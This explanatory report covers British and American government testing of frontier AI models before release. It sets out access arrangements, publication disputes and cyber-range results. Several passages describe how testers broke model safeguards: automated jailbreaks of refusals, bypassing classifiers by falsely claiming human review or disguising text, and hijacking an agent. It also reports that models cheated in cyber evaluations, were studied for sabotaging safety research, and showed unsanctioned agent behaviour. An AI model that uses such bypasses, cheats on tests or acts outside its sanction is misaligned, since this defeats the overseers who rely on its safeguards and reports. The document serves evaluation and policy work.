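# Government testing of frontier AI models before release: secret test items, voluntary access and the case for mandatory submission

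## What government pre-deployment testing is and who does it

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or to outside customers. Developers routinely do this themselves. Since late 2023, a handful of governments have done it too, through small technical institutes that ask companies for early access to their strongest models and test whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of this government testing, though neither can legally require a company to hand over a model.

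Both concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 both qualified when they appeared in 2026. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so testers have to keep deciding which ones to evaluate. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said a few months after opening that it could not evaluate every released model. It chose models by estimated risk, using proxies that included the amount of computation used in training and how easily people would be able to access the model.

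### Why governments test at all

A developer has the fullest access to its own model and the most time with it, but it also earns money from releasing the model, chooses which dangers to test for and decides how much of the results to publish. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, from November 2026, compares AI with cars. American regulators crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national safety standards, but AI has no equivalent. Developers can bring in outside evaluation firms, an idea the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted, but they can also limit what those firms see and disregard their evaluations.

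A government can test models using classified knowledge that a company lacks. Some of that knowledge concerns what real attackers already know and where they get stuck, which partly determines whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a computer network is dangerous. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs a taskforce on national security testing that by May 2026 drew on more than ten agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA). Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory reviews, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private testing firms are useful to developers but lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

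It can also compare companies. OpenAI cannot run its tests on an unreleased Google model, whereas an institute with agreements at both can set the same tasks for each. AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time DSIT (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published its annual report in July. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, some of them on models that the public had not yet seen. (One figure counts models and the other counts evaluations, so they do not rank the two institutes.)

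### The British and American institutes

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading companies also recognised that working together on testing was important. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the change to a stronger focus on national security and crime, and the institute gained a team on criminal misuse. Legally, the institute is an ordinary directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 ministers promised a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against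 AI risks*.

This funding does not give AISI a right of access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change that. They describe how fragile this goodwill proved in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Ministers announced AI protections that October, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observed in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

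The American institute also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, restructured it in June 2025 and renamed it CAISI (House Science Committee, 2026). In the US Department of Commerce announcement, Lutnick complained that officials had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). Its agreements and most of its published work carry the name CAISI, which is still more familiar.

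It has stayed inside NIST, a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce, through both changes. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties: to act as industry's main contact in government, to make voluntary agreements with developers, and to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The agreements that CAISSI signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part.

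CAISI is much smaller than Britain's AISI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at almost six times. The figures differ because Transformer counted a $10 million federal loan, spread over two years, which raises CAISI's funding to about $15 million for the year. Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff. CAISI has had no permanent director since Chris Fall left in July 2026. CyberScoop reported that NIST's director then took over as acting head.

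Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and no statute sets out its responsibilities. A bill that the House Science Committee approved in summer 2026 would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year, a little more than it has now, to do what it already does. The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

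Neither AISI nor CAISI earns anything when a model goes on sale, and in that sense both are independent of the companies. Their independence from their own governments is less clear, since each belongs to a ministry whose job includes promoting growth. The press release that announced AISI's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, on using AI to help the British economy. CAISI's duties include representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that findings might now be altered or muted in deference to the industry,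 while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Publishing test results would help settle that argument, because outsiders could check the findings. But in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported. The center still issues guidance on testing methods, but this doesn't include how particular models performed. NIST is also accepting comments until February 2027 on a draft about how to measure how much AI improves people's performance.

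Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up bodies like AISI. Early access is much rarer. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in ITPro's *Reports* in August 2026 that only Britain and the United States had it.

### What a test consists of

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can diagnose faults in bicycles. One test item might ask why a chain slips only when the rider pedals hard in the smallest gear. The item consists of the question and either its correct answer or a rule for marking the reply. If the tester writes 100 such items and the model gets 70 right, it scores 70%. In other tests, an item may be a longer task or a simulated environment for the model to work in.

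A model's score of 70% means little without a baseline, which is a result to compare it with. If amateurs with a search engine score 45% and professional mechanics score 90%, the model falls about midway between them. But if the amateurs also score 70%, the model adds nothing beyond what a search engine provides.

Now suppose the developer does not want its model to give bicycle advice. It trains the model to refuse such questions, adds a filter to block any answers the model still gives, and monitors accounts that keep asking. With these safeguards on, the model might score zero, even though it still contains the same information about bicycles.

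AISI's early work shows that test results are hard to interpret without a human baseline. Its researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Without human scores on the same questions, the results don't show how close the models had come to a trained biologist. In another project, the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks and compared models with experts on each one. AISI acknowledged that the project's conclusion, that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, rested on expert judgement, with no baseline of people working without a model.

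Question sets of this kind are broad but shallow, and AISI uses them to decide what to test in more depth. Deeper methods include red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand and try to break its safeguards; uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model; and agent evaluations, in which the model plans and uses tools such as a web browser on its own. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. In the bicycle test, for example, if the hundred questions got into the model's training data, which testers call contamination, a high score might reflect only memory.

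### Capability, safeguards and release

Three easily confused questions about a model each need a different kind of answer: what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether its developer may release it.

Capability testing measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. If the safeguards were fully in place, a tester who saw a poor score could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards had blocked it.

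Safeguard testing measures how much effort it takes to get forbidden help from the version of a model that customers will use. The New York Times watched four AISI specialists work on a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make a biological weapon. They used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it complied. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness. The newspaper reported that the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. That is a good reason not to let a strong safeguard result offset a worrying capability result, since the safeguards may fail later and the capability will remain.

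Test results can only inform a developer's decision about whether to release a model. A developer may judge that a capable model with decent safeguards will do more good than harm, or may hold it back, and either choice involves commercial and political judgements that test scores do not measure. AISI states that it is "not a regulator", does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and takes no responsibility for what companies release. It offers a secondary check, so a note in a developer's documentation that AISI tested a model does not mean AISI certified it as safe.

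CAISI does not decide on releases either, even when the US government does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days earlier. According to Transformer, however, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

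### Voluntary access, mandatory submission and licensing

Both countries now rely on voluntary access, which means a developer chooses whether to let a public body test its model and can stop doing so. Mandatory submission would make giving access a legal duty. The developer would not necessarily have to wait for approval, so it could still release the model after receiving an alarming report. Licensing would go further by requiring the government's permission before release.

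Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 keeps testing voluntary. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and it expressly states that the scheme should not be read as a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three potential weaknesses: a major developer might decline, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger. According to the report, participating companies would have closer cooperation on security but also face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

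Bills do not always fit one category. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. Developers could then generally deploy a model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. This combines mandatory submission with something close to a licence. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would instead have the government license auditors. A frontier developer would have to engage one but would not have to follow its recommendations.

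Arguments about compulsion often depend on which arrangement the speaker has in mind. The objection that officials would decide which products may reach the market applies to licensing, but it has much less force against a duty to submit models for testing that leaves the release decision with the developer. Under voluntary access, the least careful company might not take part, a problem that either form of compulsion would solve, at least in theory. All three arrangements raise a security concern, because federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers. The Congressional Research Service warns of this even for the voluntary scheme, and a law that took away the choice to stay out would put more of those details in one place.

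## Getting access to a model before release, and reporting what is found

Because access is voluntary, an institute and a developer must agree on which version of a model the institute will test, how closely and for how long it can examine that version, and what it may publish. Those terms largely determine how much the test can prove.

### Choosing the model and the version

UK AISI's early rule was to test systems that looked likely to match or beat the best existing model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* concedes that this rule could miss other risky systems. It also describes a fuller timetable, in which testers would examine a model when it overtook the previous best during training, when its developer added a tool such as web search, and when outsiders found a way to get better results from models. The last two usually happen after launch, so a single test before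 launch cannot cover them.

The next choice is which version to test. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Using an early checkpoint gives testers more time, since the final version may reach them only days before launch. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one, though it says that defining "similar enough" is an open scientific question. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model may change so much in its last month that the results no longer describe what the public gets. Testers can check for this by rerunning a small set of items on the final version and comparing the scores.

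AISI has tested unfinished versions of models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as assistants inside a simulated AI company. One was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so strictly speaking the findings about it apply to that snapshot and not to the model Anthropic later sold.

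### Agreeing terms

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out.

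CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing partnerships in May 2026. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, making five developers in total. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five as every major American frontier lab, though they do not include Meta.

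NIST's stated purposes for the 2026 agreements include voluntary product improvements and a clearer government understanding of how American AI compares with foreign competitors. The agreements also cover assessments after release. Specialists from other agencies give CAISI regular feedback through its national security taskforce, TRAINS.

Neither announcement specifies how many days of access CAISI gets, which versions or internal details a developer must supply, whether a company may edit or delay a report, or what happens if one side wants to leave. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but without these details outsiders cannot judge how thorough any of them was.

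White House officials told CAISI to take down the 2026 announcement while they completed an executive order on AI testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The administration declined to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework that followed. It did so despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

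### What each kind of access can establish

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, a tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, and sometimes also its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. The public interface gives the weakest black-box access, because filters hide what the model can do and query limits may leave too few attempts for reliable statistics.

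A developer can give testers better access without exposing the model's internals by reducing its safeguards, as developers frequently do for CAISI. It can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and switch off the filters. Testers can then compare the results with those from the protected version. The model's chain of thought may also show whether it failed at a task or avoided it.

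A single success in black-box testing proves that a model can do a task. Showing that it can't is much harder, because even a hundred failures may only mean that the tester chose the wrong prompts. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

Grey-box access lets testers see some of the internals, which may include the probability that the model gives to each possible next word or how the safety filters rate a request. Suppose a model, answering without reasoning first, picks the right option on a multiple-choice item 30% of the time. A tester who can see the probabilities can read off the 30% directly, while one who sees only the answers has to estimate it by asking repeatedly, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points after 100 attempts.

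Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. This gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. It matters most when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model, since they could bring out abilities that the tester would miss without fine-tuning.

White-box access, the deepest kind, lets testers inspect and change a model's internal states while it works, and retrain it towards goals of their own. They might look for internal signs that a model is concealing an ability, or alter its internal states to bring the ability out. Charnock and colleagues expect this to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from models whose internals are openly available. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model.

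The same researchers define three levels that combine model access, information and time, and match them to the standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Level | Access to the model | Information for testers | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and chain of thought | System prompt, broad description of training topics, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
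| 2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and word probabilities | Also tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| 3 | White-box | Also a breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

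Information from the developer can change how outside testers interpret a result. If they can read the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, they may find that the model failed a question because of an instruction rather than a lack of knowledge. They can also compare their scores with the developer's own, and a much lower outside score suggests that their test missed something. Companies do not always share their results. Instead of sharing its results with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones.

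Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version for a cyberattack. People who test models from several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with measures such as temporary accounts, audit trails and confidentiality agreements, and that level 2 is "clearly within reach". They base much of this on practice in other industries. Such measures are less certain to stop a determined state from stealing the details of a frontier model.

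Where a test runs determines whose secrets are at risk. If it runs on the company's servers, the model never leaves them, but the company could record the test items. AISI therefore asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. A classified government environment protects the items and any intelligence behind them, but the developer may have to trust the government with its model. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has been working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to test models while keeping data confidential. Such tools still need to become more efficient before testers can rely on them for very large models.

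AISI also restricts information among its own staff. It divides them into groups that see only what their role requires, and gives each company and each pre-deployment test a code name.

### Fitting the tests into the time available

Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but testers have often had far less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators, including AISI, had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less. They found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days of access.

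AISI's *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing, which show what a short window rules out:

- Light testing uses automated tests to search for signs of danger. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks once staff have checked and reported the results.
- Standard testing adds manual work, such as developing new attacks and studying individual successes and failures. It takes one to two weeks.
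- Elevated testing brings in full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, and can take several weeks.

A worrying result at one tier of testing is supposed to trigger the next. But if AISI has access for a week, it might finish the automated tests just as its access ends. The shortage of time would then be worst for the most alarming models, because they need the slower tests. To prevent this, an agreement could extend access automatically when an early result crosses a threshold both sides set in advance.

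AISI saves time by preparing before the model arrives. Its researchers design the experiments, have them reviewed and write a draft report that sets out the expected form of the results and headline claims. They choose the final prompts and settings once they have the model. This resembles preregistration in medical trials, where researchers commit to a method before seeing the data. The draft may also make the final report harder to soften, since colleagues can compare the claims in each.

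Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, a tester who can see word probabilities needs fewer attempts to reach a precise estimate. But long internal documents are of little use to a tester who has no time to read them.

### Briefing the developer and retesting after fixes

AISI aims to report its findings early enough before release for the developer to act on them. It has to give the developer enough detail to fix a weakness without revealing its own full testing method. Findings about national security are harder to disclose, and AISI said in *Early lessons* that it was still working out how to do so.

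The best public evidence of what this process changes comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the two institutes had found in their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for its user. At first, CAISI thought attackers could not exploit the flaws. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

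CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped it understand how the system worked, but it later tested attacks on the released product. The case is good evidence for continuing to test after launch, but weaker evidence that a short test before launch would have caught the problem.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI prototype safeguards, helpful-only models and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again. The two teams met roughly every week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which included universal jailbreaks, methods that get past safeguards across many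 different harmful requests. OpenAI responded by changing its product, its enforcement of rules and the training of its filters.

By the end, AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak was still possible, but it took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary attackers before they found one. AISI also had tools and information that real attackers would lack, so some of the failures it found would have been much harder for them to discover.

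Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers, the filters that look for attempts to obtain dangerous help. Government testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material and by disguising harmful text in various ways. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. One jailbreak exposed such a general problem that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. When it published its account, Anthropic was still making improvements based on another jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system.

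Both companies found that deeper access made the testing more productive. Anthropic gave testers versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. It also showed them the scores its filters gave each attempt. AISI seems to have had much less access a year earlier. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critical forum post from 2024, argued that AISI had probably received only the shallowest access to that model, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access.

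These accounts show that government testing can lead to real repairs, but not how many weaknesses remained, because neither company published a full list of findings or a measure of its safeguards before and after. The companies also wrote the detailed accounts themselves. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

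### Publishing the results

Governments published results more openly in 2024. AISI released its first results that May, from tests of five models that were already public. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The British and American institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

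In that first joint test, each institute ran its own tests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their methods and findings together in a detailed technical report four weeks after Anthropic released the model. They later tested o1 on cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said that OpenAI received the findings before releasing o1. The models are long out of date, but the reports show that two governments could test the same unreleased system and publish what they found.

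When findings are published after release, as with Claude, the developer can act on them before launch, but customers cannot take them into account until later. Publishing earlier could reveal a commercial product or describe a weakness before the company has fixed it. A short fixed delay would deal with both concerns, but an open-ended one would let a company or a ministry hold back a report until people had lost interest in the model.

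In June 2026, US officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, ordered CAISI to stop publishing its reports, Hindustan Times reported. The pause was to last while the administration put its new executive order into effect, and internal testing continued. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. CAISI had still not resumed publication in November.

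The public now depends more on system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. Without CAISI's own reports, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing or reported findings that nobody published.

### Whether dependence on goodwill softens reports

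An institute that relies on a company for access to its next model has a reason to be gentle about the current one. Without falsifying anything, it could choose milder wording, leave out an awkward test or agree to wait. Narayan, Britain's AI minister, acknowledged in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent its access is.

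Companies can also influence an evaluation before anyone writes a report. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding", with companies explaining what they expected their models to do. Some of this help is valuable, since a developer's engineers know how to get the best performance from their model. But the help can also steer testers towards dangers the company has already thought of.

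Still, the institutes have published many findings unwelcome to companies. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, concluded that the 2024 report on Claude revealed significant shortcomings in both biological risk and safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that in 2026 AISI published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

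Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI that September. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was retaliating against AISI.

OpenAI has campaigned for the administration to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. That counts against the idea that developers tolerate government testers only while the testers are weak. This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI may prefer a civilian agency it knows to security officials who might delay a release.

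An institute that publishes critical reports may still withhold other findings. In the clearest known case of suppression, CAISI's own government halted its reports. A legal right of access would make an institute less dependent on companies but would not protect it from ministers. To be protected from ministers, it would also need a rule that it publishes its findings by a fixed date, with cuts only for dangerous details and genuine trade secrets, and a public list of every evaluation it has completed, so that a missing report would be obvious.

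## Testing what a model can do in a cyberattack

Cyberattack is one of the easier dangers to test for, because a tester can build a simulated network, tell a model to break into it and have a computer check whether the attack worked. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has repeatedly had to replace its tests with harder ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginners' tasks. By April 2026, one model could do work that would take a professional days.

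### Building the test

Testers start with a threat officials might worry about, such as a criminal who knows some programming, has never broken into a company and wants control of a firm's network. They work out which skills this person lacks and write tasks that require those skills. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how this kind of risk modelling led the institute to move from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own environments.

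AISI's larger set of tests covers one skill at a time, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking weak cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The tasks follow the "capture the flag" format, in which the tester hides a string of characters in a target system and the model succeeds if it retrieves it.

AISI grades each task by the experience a person would need to do it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown for 70 of its 96 tasks: 18 suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and eight suit experts with more than ten. Because there are only eight expert tasks, a model that learns to reliably solve one more of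 them raises its expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It uses these times to calculate a "time horizon" for each model. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks take a person, then finds the task length at which success falls to 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The estimates are less reliable for the best models, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and few people have been timed on them.

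The tester also has to set the model's tools and budget. The tools come in a harness, the software that lets a model run commands, read the results and keep notes. The budget is usually a number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI commonly gives a model five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million or 50 million tokens per attempt, and scores it by its success rate. The tester still has to check how the model got its answers. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

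### Isolated tasks and cyber ranges

Isolated tasks are cheap enough to use in large numbers, and they help to show which skills a model lacks. But a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to put them together. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would complete all 32 only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Models can retry, so their success depends heavily on whether they notice their mistakes and recover, which isolated tasks do little to measure. Ghanem adds that capture-the-flag tasks are unrealistic in other ways, including that they poorly represent defenders' monitoring.

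A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model attempts a whole attack. It tests planning and persistence as well as technical skill. But ranges take a long time to build, so a tester has only a few, and one awkward step can keep a model from reaching the later steps. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack the industrial equipment.

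It can also be hard to tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. For these reasons, AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its isolated tasks. The two are most useful together. If a model stalls on a range at a step that needs reverse engineering, its score on isolated reverse-engineering tasks may help explain why.

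### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. AISI built the weaknesses into the network and arranged them in sequence. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the model could break in.

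AISI counts both how many runs reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average. The limits and numbers of runs have varied:

| Model | Runs at the highest limit | Highest token limit | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 10 million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 100 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 100 million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 100 million | 0 |
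| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10 | 100 million | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 million | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 100 million | 6 |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not much better than Opus 4.6. The range may have a difficult stretch near the middle, after which a model has a good chance of reaching the end.

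The newer version of Mythos Preview was a later checkpoint of the same model. It succeeded in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the earlier checkpoint, but that is too few runs to be confident that the improvement was real. However, the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had never done.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not far behind. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which later released the model's weights. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported. Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it only about three months earlier. Other open-weight models did less well. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

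AISI concluded from the Mythos Preview result only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. The test range had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

### Why the budget and the harness change the score

GPT-4o's zero in the table is weak evidence that it couldn't finish The Last Ones, because it had a budget of only 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished with a budget below 30 million. GPT-4o would probably have failed with a larger budget too, but this test can't show that.

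Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely made much difference, because models tended to get stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, in which newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

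Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take around 660 million tokens. Testing for the upper limit of a model's ability can therefore quickly become expensive, even though AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

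A small token budget also understates models' abilities most on long tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. AISI found that a task that takes people ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

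The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Using the smaller limit, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

There is still a good case for the small limit. AISI has kept it so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without any limit the latest models solve too many of the tasks for it to calculate a time horizon. A sensible scheme would use a small fixed budget to follow the trend and a much larger one to estimate the most a model can do, and it would not compare scores between the two.

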